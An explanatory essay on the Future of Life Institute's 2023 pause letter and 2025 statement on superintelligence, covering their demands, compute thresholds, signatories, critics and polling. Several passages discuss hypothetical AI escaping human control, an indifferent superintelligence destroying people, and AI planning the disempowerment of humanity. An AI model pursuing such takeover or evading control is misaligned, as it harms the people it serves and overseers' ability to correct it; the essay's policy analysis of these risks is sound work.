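# The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter and 2025 statement on superintelligence

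## What the 2023 letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, about a week earlier. In October 2025 the institute released the "Statement on Superintelligence", which called for a prohibition on building AI that far outperforms every human at essentially every mental task. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that such a system would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported building it.

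### The organisation behind both

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale dangers from technology, mainly AI but also nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Five people founded it in March 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the researchers Victoria Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. FLI's *Our people* page lists the same five as its current board. When the pause letter came out, Tegmark was president and Aguirre was executive director. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), published that September about speeches at the United Nations, lists him as president and CEO. Tegmark is now chair.

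FLI's early appeals were mild and did not ask anyone to stop doing anything. In January 2015 it circulated an open letter, signed by many leading AI researchers, that called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", as Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) described it. Musk's $10 million paid for a grants programme. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER, 2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical research, and that Tallinn had funded the conference where this effort began. Two years later FLI published a set of principles from a meeting at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. One was that advanced AI "should be planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources".

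Musk's money no longer matters much to FLI's budget. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a gift that left FLI with an endowment of about $666 million. According to FLI's *Finances* page, Buterin is its largest donor by far and has no role in its decisions. FLI refuses donations from big technology companies and from any company trying to build human-level AI, including Musk's. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than half of it on grants to other charities.

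### Some terms

A model such as GPT-4 is stored as a very large file of numbers. The training run is the computation that sets those numbers, by adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts huge amounts of text well. It happens before anyone uses the model, and for the largest models it occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in that run, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (Filan, 2024) explains a FLOP as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. More training compute has generally meant a more capable model, so people who want to regulate AI often use it as a measure.

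Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at almost any cognitive task. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all such tasks. FLI aimed the pause letter at systems leading toward AGI, and the word "superintelligence" appears only in the title of a book in the letter's footnotes.

### The argument

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter after consulting the heads of several non-profits, as well as AI experts including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. FLI now counts 31,810 other signatories, who first saw the letter when FLI asked them to sign.

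FLI's argument starts from the claim that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". In a footnote, it cites two papers as evidence: OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, and a study of GPT-4 by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. Both companies had an interest in GPT-4 looking impressive, though that doesn't make the papers wrong.

The letter's next premise is that nobody, including the makers, can "understand, predict, or reliably control" these systems. It then argues that the makers are racing each other and so are not taking the care that the Asilomar principle demands. FLI expanded on the point about racing a week later in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), where it guessed that the heads of the laboratories would themselves like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on. If so, each of them might prefer everyone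 stopping to everyone continuing, but none would stop alone. A public commitment by all of them at once would relieve the pressure.

The letter then asks whether to let machines flood us with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and whether to risk losing control of our civilisation. FLI says such choices "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". A reader can agree with this while thinking the talk of AGI is hype, and FLI was content with that. It acknowledged in the FAQ that it might be wrong about how near AGI was.

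The last premise is that developers bear the burden of proof. FLI wrote that laboratories should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, with stronger grounds for confidence required when the possible effects are larger. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast their compute grew. FLI agreed and added, "That point is now."

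Taken at face value, this last step supports more than FLI asked for. If nobody should build a powerful system without well-founded confidence, then the halt should last until someone has that confidence. FLI instead asked for a halt of "at least" six months, which allows a longer one but doesn't require it, and the letter contains no test for when training may resume.

### The demand

FLI asked for the pause to cover "all key actors" and to be "public and verifiable", so that no laboratory could secretly continue. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It did not say which governments, how quickly, or for how long.

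The letter asked AI laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing compliance. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard of proof in criminal trials and a very high bar for any technology. In a footnote, FLI claims "ample legal precedent" for this standard, but it cites a principle from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That principle allows reasonable risk, so it supports a weaker standard than the letter's.

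Alongside the pause, FLI wanted developers to work with policymakers on, at a minimum:

- new regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar methods for telling real material from synthetic, and for tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
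- institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy"

FLI wrote in its FAQ that the pause would affect "a very small pool of actors", and said it did not want to pause AI development in general. Companies could keep selling the models they had already released, including GPT-4, and could train new ones up to GPT-4's level. FLI also encouraged research to make existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust.

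### Objections to the design

The letter never defines "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI raised this objection in its FAQ and answered that most researchers consider the total computation in a training run a good proxy for power, so a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold". FLI did not say what the threshold should be.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hoped that the companies would use the six months to coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It admitted that the wider governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer", but argued that a pause would help to gather the political will for them. FLI also argued that rivals would not benefit much because six months is "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". These two arguments are in tension. If the governance measures take years, either the pause ends with most of the work undone, or it goes on for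 years and the reassurance about rivals no longer holds. FLI also argued that nobody wins by launching an uncontrollable system, which holds for a pause of any length but will persuade only people who already accept the premise about control.

FLI cited an earlier meeting at Asilomar as a precedent, the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing genes from one organism into another. Scientists had already halted some of these experiments because of the possible hazards. The conference ruled out certain experiments and set rules for the rest, and biotechnology flourished. This shows that researchers can stop, write rules and start again, but those who stopped were mostly academics with no products to sell, whereas the pause letter was aimed at companies that FLI itself described as locked in a race.

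OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained in April 2023 that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, and responded, "We are not and won't for some time." The published text makes no such claim. The correction still matters for the pause's design, because a six-month halt might not have delayed OpenAI's next flagship model at all. Altman's complaint about nuance was fair, and the FAQ's suggestion of a compute threshold only partly addresses it.

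### GPT-4 as a fixed line

A regulator following the FAQ's suggestion could have drawn the line at GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used to train AI models, estimates this at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 21 followed by 24 zeros, based on the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch's list of publicly known models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP goes up to mid-2025 and has 33 entries. Fourteen have higher estimates than GPT-4, one has the same estimate, and nine have lower ones. Another eight have no estimate, but Epoch judges that they probably reached 10²⁵ FLOP.

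| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 |
| o3-mini, o4-mini | probably under 10²⁵ | under 0.5 |

The number of models trained with more compute than GPT-4 must be much higher by now, and a threshold that applied to a handful of companies in 2023 would now apply to many more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly five times GPT-4's compute, by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. Adding the dozen models on the older list that fall between GPT-4's compute and 10²⁶ FLOP would bring the total above forty. Training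 runs on GPT-4's scale have also become routine. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that a single site could complete that many each month.

A rule based on training compute would also miss models that it ought to catch. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini probably took less than half of GPT-4's training compute, yet they are far better at mathematics and programming. Part of the reason is that they do a lot of extra computation while answering, which a measure of training compute leaves out. Ranking by training compute also fails among the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* says that GPT-5, the later and stronger model, came from a smaller final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 overall if its experiments are included, but a rule about single training runs would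 leave them out.

Better algorithms also raise the level of ability that a fixed compute limit permits. Suppose, purely for illustration, that improved methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. Matching GPT-4 would take 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and an eighth of that, 2.6 × 10²⁴, in 2026. A laboratory that used 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would still be just under a limit set at GPT-4's compute, but its model would be as capable as one that would have needed 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, more than seven times what GPT-4 took.

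Verification is also hard. Only nine of the 33 estimates on the list count as high-precision, and GPT-4's is not one of them. When Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so no outsider could say with confidence which side of the line GPT-4 Turbo falls on. The companies know their own figures. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) was still urging them to publish those figures in December 2026.

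These are minor objections to a six-month halt. At the hypothetical rate above, algorithms would improve by a factor of about 1.4 in that time, which is smaller than the error in many of the estimates. The objections matter more if the halt is extended, or if governments impose the moratorium that FLI named as the fallback, because someone then has to keep lowering the threshold. The new regulators on FLI's list could have done this, but they did not yet exist in March 2023.

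## How the pause letter was received and what followed

### Who signed

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, advised on the letter and signed it. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. A few signatories, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, ran AI companies, as Kahn (2023) noted in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

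Kahn's figure of over 1,100 signatories is for 29 March 2023, when the news broke. Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* put the number at more than 1,800. It was almost 28,000 by 9 May, according to D+C's *Corporate power*, and more than 30,000 by the autumn, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*.

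Some of the early signatures were fake. FLI had sent the letter out under embargo, but it got onto social media before FLI was ready to check who was signing. Pranksters added Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthony Aguirre told Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that FLI had removed both names and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, along with the rapper Ja Rule's. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* cited a Vice report of fake signatures from Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

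FLI stopped displaying new names while it caught up on checks, and said it had directly verified the names near the top of the list. The signatures of famous people are therefore reliable, but the totals are less so.

### Why they signed

Weeks before publication, FLI had personally asked hundreds of researchers and people in the industry to sign. *Why They're Worried*, a study by two MIT students (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), examined what early signatories believed. The students emailed 143 of them, the first hundred with public addresses plus nearly everyone with a link to MIT. Thirty-seven replied, and 21 of those gave interviews.

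Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and several disagreed with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They signed anyway because they thought AI development was going too fast and wanted somebody to say so in public. Some hoped to get regulators' attention. Others were thinking of the companies. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, said that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious".

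Most of them were worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, people becoming attached to chatbots, and a few companies gaining too much power, rather than extinction. Vardi wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger" and leave doomsday aside. A minority did fear extinction, a view the press tended to attribute to everyone on the list. James Koppel, a software researcher, said that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build it.

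This was a student paper for an MIT course, and the sample is small and skewed. About three quarters of the people contacted did not reply. Most of the conversations took place in late April and early May, when it was already obvious that nobody would pause, so people may remember their expectations as lower than they were. Still, the study is good evidence that a signature did not mean agreement with the letter. Struckman and Kupiec also give a total of over 50,000 signatures, well above FLI's own count. The difference may be names FLI had collected but not checked.

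### Present harms

The first work that the letter cites is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the risks of ever larger language models. The four criticized the letter in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these.

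DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from the research institute that Gebru founded, says that the harms come from what people and companies do with automated systems now. It says that regulation should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. It also objects to the letter's origins. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, it calls FLI a "longtermist" organisation, meaning one that gives great moral weight to the far future, and links it to a vision of enhanced posthumans colonising space. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, added that the hype would probably benefit the companies that the letter was supposed to regulate.

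FLI replied in its FAQ that it cared about both kinds of harm. Among present harms it named discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and it pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. The letter's questions about propaganda and lost jobs also come before its question about nonhuman minds. The charge that FLI ignored present harms is therefore too strong. It is a better objection to the pause than to the letter's text, because the pause would not have affected the systems already causing harm.

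Max Tegmark also defended the citation, telling Reuters that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. That defense doesn't work here, because the sentence is about the profound risks that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose, and Emily Bender and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors call such intelligence imaginary. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom the letter also cites, had a similar complaint. Her paper argued that present-day AI could already worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change without reaching human level. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was also cited but stood by the letter. He thought it sensible to prepare for unlikely events with devastating consequences.

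### Too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, wrote in TIME that he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger and asked for too little. He did say that a six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium".

He argued that six months was far too short, because making a smarter-than-human AI safe might take thirty years or more. He thought the danger would begin once AI became smarter than humans, and that a laboratory could cross that point without noticing. Researchers normally learn from failed attempts, but in his view the first serious failure here would leave nobody to learn from it. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exemption for governments or armies, and a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. States would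 track every specialised chip sold, and would have to be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. In a later note he denied having proposed nuclear strikes, and said that treaties depend on force and that people who advocate them should admit it.

If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, the objection that six months is too short is hard to answer except on political grounds. Koppel, who shared much of his fear, told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter aimed to get as many people as possible behind "some common ground". Vardi and most of the others in the study would surely not have signed a call for airstrikes. Yudkowsky himself did not expect governments to adopt his plan.

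### The case against slowing down

Andrew Ng, a deep learning pioneer who now runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, discussed the letter with LeCun in April 2023. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun said the proposal "smacks me of a new wave of obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press. He thought governments should regulate products but not research, because research is how products become safer.

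But LeCun went on to say that OpenAI was no longer doing research. He said it had become a business that revealed nothing about how its models worked, and that it was doing "product development", which governments might reasonably regulate. OpenAI was the company the pause would have affected most, so by his own distinction between research and product development, LeCun had less reason to object to the pause than he suggested.

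Both men also thought that human-level AI was decades away. LeCun asked how anyone could design seatbelts for a car that doesn't exist. Ng imagined a fifty-year journey and saw little use in a six-month stop near the beginning. This argument is good only if the estimate is right. Tegmark, by contrast, cited a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2026. Now that 2026 is nearly over, that forecast looks somewhat early, but LeCun and Ng's estimate looks much too late.

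LeCun also argued that humans want to dominate because they are a social species, and that AI will have no such drive unless someone builds it in. He thought it very unlikely that people clever enough to build superintelligence would be unable to give it good objectives. But Yudkowsky's worry doesn't depend on AI having a drive to dominate, because an AI that is indifferent to people could still destroy them in pursuit of something else. He claims that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about people. LeCun responded by predicting that future systems would have new designs and be much easier to control, but he did not say what the designs would be.

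Ng gave the practical objections more briefly in his newsletter, Ng (2023), *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*. He argued that a pause would delay valuable products, that the laboratories would never agree to one, and that governments would do even more damage by imposing it. He was right that the laboratories wouldn't agree. His complaint about delay is in tension with his point that six months is too short to matter. The two aren't strictly contradictory, because a patient or student might miss something useful in those months even if safety researchers gained nothing from them.

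In the conversation with LeCun, he also rejected FLI's comparison with the 1975 Asilomar conference. He said an engineered virus could escape and infect people, but an AI that outwitted billions of humans was implausible "for decades or maybe centuries". He accepted that containment rules make sense when a danger is real, so his disagreement with FLI was mostly about whether the danger from AI was real.

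### Who would have to stop

Bill Gates did not sign, although his name briefly appeared on the list. He said in April 2023 that he did not think "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges". FLI had asked "all key actors" to pause, but it could not make any of them do so, least of all those in other countries. In Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, Tegmark responded that people overstate the problem of China. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party is terrified that some company will build a superintelligence and overthrow it, so the party has its own reasons to restrain Chinese laboratories. His argument holds only if the party believes that superintelligence is near and hard to control, which many Western governments did not believe.

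Spinellis made a more pointed version of the complaint in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, arguing that a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would mainly constrain OpenAI and give everyone else time to catch up, including companies that employed some of the signatories. Tegmark found it "quite hilarious" that people suspected Musk of slowing down the competition, and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. That reply addressed Musk's motives, but Spinellis was right about the pause's effects. A laboratory still behind GPT-4 could have kept training throughout, though OpenAI might have lost little because it was not yet training GPT-5.

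Musk did not help Tegmark's case when he announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, less than four months after the letter came out. xAI later trained models well beyond GPT-4's scale.

### What came of it

No laboratory paused. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google hardly responded, as Meyer (2023) reported in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Kahn that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety, but did not commit the company to anything. By the autumn Google was about to release its Gemini model and OpenAI was adding images to GPT-4. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and a former OpenAI board member, dismissed the letter as virtue signalling.

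That September, Tegmark told Albergotti he had never expected an immediate pause. He said people had been afraid to voice their anxiety in case others called them "Luddite scaremongers", and his main aim was to make voicing it respectable. This fits what the signatories told Struckman and Kupiec, but it fits less well with FLI's FAQ of March 2023, which describes a pause by the racing companies as "the central hope". FLI could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, but anyone who read the letter in March would have thought a pause was what it wanted most.

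Tegmark credited the letter with hearings in the US Senate, politicians feeling free to ask questions, and polls in which two thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. He also mentioned the international AI summit that Britain was to host in November. All of these came after the letter, but also after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which hundreds of millions of people could try for themselves. Senators would probably have held hearings about such products without the letter. The polls are even weaker evidence of its influence. To show that the letter changed opinion, a pollster would need to have asked the same question before and after it, and even then GPT-4's release a week earlier would make it hard to isolate the letter's effect.

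According to the Future of Life Institute, UNESCO used the pause letter within days to press its member states to act on the AI ethics principles they had already adopted. In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington think tank, filed a formal complaint asking the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The think tank's president had signed the letter, but the letter probably did not prompt the complaint, which would have taken time to write. Signing did little harm to people's standing in official circles. Ian Hogarth, a British investor who had signed, later chaired the UK government's taskforce on advanced AI models.

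The best evidence that the letter changed the public conversation is a complaint from Ng, who opposed it and had no reason to flatter FLI. He said the proposal had received "far more attention than I think it deserved", and that the "doomsayers" were beating the optimists at framing the story of AI. Evidence that the letter slowed anyone's work is much weaker. Reiner believed the companies had become more cautious, but said it was impossible to know.

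### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 the heads of the leading laboratories did sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's organisation. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed.

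The one-sentence statement was much easier to sign than the pause letter because it asked no company to do anything. A laboratory could endorse it and still start new training runs. But it put on record that the people building these systems thought extinction was a risk worth worrying about, an idea critics had called science fiction in March.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, declined to sign the pause letter in March 2023 because he found it deeply flawed, but he was glad that it existed. He took back that approval in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, writing, "This was a mistake. I was wrong." He argued that the letter weakened the impact of the better statement that followed, and that for years people used it "as a club with which to browbeat or mock" anyone who worried about advanced AI. They would claim, usually falsely, that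 any such person must have wanted to halt AI in 2023.

His second reason is believable, since he took part in the arguments he describes. He offers no evidence for the first, and it is hard to see what would count as evidence. The statement came out two months after the letter and still won the signatures the letter had failed to get. The letter may even have helped, by making a sentence with no demands look moderate. One signatory of the letter wrote under *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the new statement, that the letter had "genuinely helped the discourse". The same commenter preferred some things about the statement, because its short text and short list of public figures made it easier to verify and harder to drag off topic.

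## What the 2025 statement would prohibit, and the objections to it

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* makes its demand in one sentence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before there is" both of the following:

1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

In a short paragraph above the demand, FLI welcomes AI tools and lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction. It also says it wants to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means that people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that the others know. A researcher who thinks the race is reckless will probably keep quiet if they assume colleagues disagree, but a long public list of names can change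 that.

The 2025 statement is much less detailed than the pause letter. FLI doesn't specify which laboratories or governments should act, when the prohibition would start, how long it could last or how compliance would be checked. "Not lifted before" means that the prohibition can't end until both conditions hold, but developers have no promise that a government would lift it even then. A laboratory could still start training a successor to its best model immediately, provided the successor would not be superintelligent, so the prohibition's effect depends almost entirely on how that word is defined.

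### What counts as superintelligence

The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive ...". FLI's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; now dated March 2026 on FLI's website), uses a looser definition, describing AI capable of "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". If a regulator listed a hundred such tasks, an AI that beat every human at 51 of them would meet the press release's definition, but to meet the statement's it would have to win at perhaps 95 or more, and by a clear margin.

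A recent case shows why the definition matters. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge and Claude had done something that no human had managed alone in 167 years. But proving theorems is only one kind of cognitive task, and Alpöge guided the approach until late in the work, according to the account Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude does not surpass people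 at everything, so it is not a superintelligence by the statement's definition. By the press release's definition, the answer depends on how someone counts tasks, and a model that also writes software and reasons about law better than most professionals might be close to surpassing people at "most" of them.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, had already made a similar case to FLI's Max Tegmark when they debated the statement in late 2025 on a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira. The transcript is in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball imagined an AI that had largely solved mathematics, made a century of scientific progress in a decade or less, sped up AI research, and was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it inherently dangerous. He argued that a prohibition would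 need a law defining superintelligence, and that the definition would probably cover systems like this one. He thought legislators would in practice just ban whichever model was two generations away.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligence in both Britain and the United States. The American bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system need only match humans to be covered, and the summary doesn't specify which humans. Today's best models arguably qualify already.

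| Definition | Standard of comparison | Range of tasks | Does it cover Claude in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's statement | significantly better than all humans | essentially all | No |
| FLI's press release | better than all humans | most | Arguable |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | as good as humans | a broad range | Probably |

FLI is not responsible for how two members of Congress define their terms, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Still, the bill would cover useful systems, as Ball said a law would.

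The statement's own definition has the opposite fault of being too narrow. An AI could beat everyone at hacking, persuasion and AI research, yet fall short of "essentially all" tasks because of a poor long-term memory. The prohibition would not cover it, even though it might do the damage that FLI fears. Sanders and Casar address this with a second test, which covers any AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", however uneven its other abilities.

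Zvi, who signed the statement, reads it as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. This reading helps with the uneven AI, if that AI is good enough at research to build a superintelligent successor. It also helps with timing, since a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do before training it. But somebody has to estimate the chance. In the debate, Tegmark put the probability of losing control of AI at over 90% if nobody regulates it, and Ball put the probability of doom at around 0.01%. Ball later said he had made his number up on the spot because he didn't consider the concept serious. Even so, the two are unlikely to agree on which training runs are too risky.

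### Scientific consensus

FLI's first condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely, which is stricter than agreeing that it "can be done" safely. Under a literal reading, someone would have to discover a safe method, and scientists would also have to trust whoever is building the system to use it.

FLI doesn't say which scientists count toward a broad consensus or how many must agree. In the debate, Tegmark wanted independent experts with no money at stake, which rules out anyone employed by an AI company. That rule is sensible for drug approvals, but many of the people who best understand the most capable AI models work for the companies that make them, so a panel without them would lose much of the relevant knowledge.

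The signatories disagree on whether the condition can ever be met. Yoshua Bengio wrote in the press release that "to safely advance toward superintelligence", we must work out how to design AI that is incapable of harming people. The actor Stephen Fry wrote that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power we could neither understand nor control, in which case the prohibition would be permanent.

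Ball objected that nobody can settle the question by speculating, and that researchers have to build the system, or at least large parts of it, and study it under constraint. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do that, giving it a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Ball thought this could itself be dangerous, especially if the group were some kind of global government cartel. He also doubted that countries would cooperate enough to create one.

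This is the best argument against the statement, but it doesn't prove as much as Ball wanted. Researchers can learn a good deal by testing methods of control on weaker systems, which the statement allows. Tegmark also pointed out that before a company may start building a nuclear reactor, it must calculate the risk of a meltdown and show that it is below one in 10,000 years. Engineers can do that because they understand reactor physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. So at some point, building superintelligence may well be the only way to learn more. But if a failure at that point could be irreversible, as Tegmark believes, then Ball's argument is a reason not to build it.

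The monopoly comes from the conditions, not the prohibition. Under a permanent ban on building superintelligence, nobody would need a licence to study it. This explains why Ball, in a remark Zvi quotes, said he would have "remained silent" if the statement had just said we should never build it. His worry was the "until proven safe" part. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, because he imagined that FLI had added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. Zvi suspected that Ball would have objected anyway.

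### Public buy-in

Stuart Russell, who signed both of FLI's appeals, said of the second, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause extinction. That fairly describes the first condition but leaves out the second, which would keep superintelligence illegal until the public strongly wanted it, even if every scientist considered it safe.

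FLI doesn't say which public it means, or whether a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament would count. One critic, who had signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023, was happy with the first condition but refused to sign the 2025 statement because of the second. After decades in California, with its many ballot measures, this critic didn't trust direct democracy with a critical decision and thought free speech, immigration and free markets might all have failed such a test. The critic accepted that the statement doesn't require a referendum, but thought a popular vote or a poll was the most likely way to find out what people want. A reader of Zvi's newsletter asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions.

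Cellphones are a poor comparison because people could decline to buy one. Nobody could opt out of a world with superintelligence, which is a good reason to ask people first. But public opinion shifts with the news, so a government could lift the prohibition after one good year and regret it a year later.

FLI did try to measure opinion. It released a national US poll alongside the statement, and Hardin gives three results:

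- 64% thought that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.
- 73% supported robust regulation of AI.
- 5% supported the current situation of unregulated development.

These are the press release's paraphrases, and "robust regulation" can mean anything from product labels to a licensing system. The 64% result is the closest to the statement, but it concerns only scientific agreement. It is also good evidence that the second condition was not met in October 2025.

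In the same press release Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", and he repeated the number several times in the debate. He got it by subtracting the 5% who supported unregulated development from 100%. The 95% therefore includes anyone who wants light rules and a fast pace, and presumably anyone who had no opinion. Only 64% agreed that superintelligence should wait for the scientists, so at least 31% of the sample were counted in Tegmark's 95% without having agreed to that. FLI could have led with the 64%, which is a clear majority, instead of exaggerating.

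### Safety standards instead of a definition

Tegmark replied to Ball's point about definitions that a law doesn't need to define superintelligence. It can list the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons or overthrowing the US government, and require each company to show independent experts that its system won't cause them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already works this way. A company runs clinical trials to measure a drug's benefits and harms, and the FDA decides whether the benefits outweigh the harms, without keeping a list of forbidden side effects.

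His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects its makers had not foreseen. He said it had harmed over 100,000 American babies. In fact it harmed around 10,000, nearly all of them outside the United States. Few were American because an FDA reviewer refused to approve the drug, which supports his argument better than his own version of the story does.

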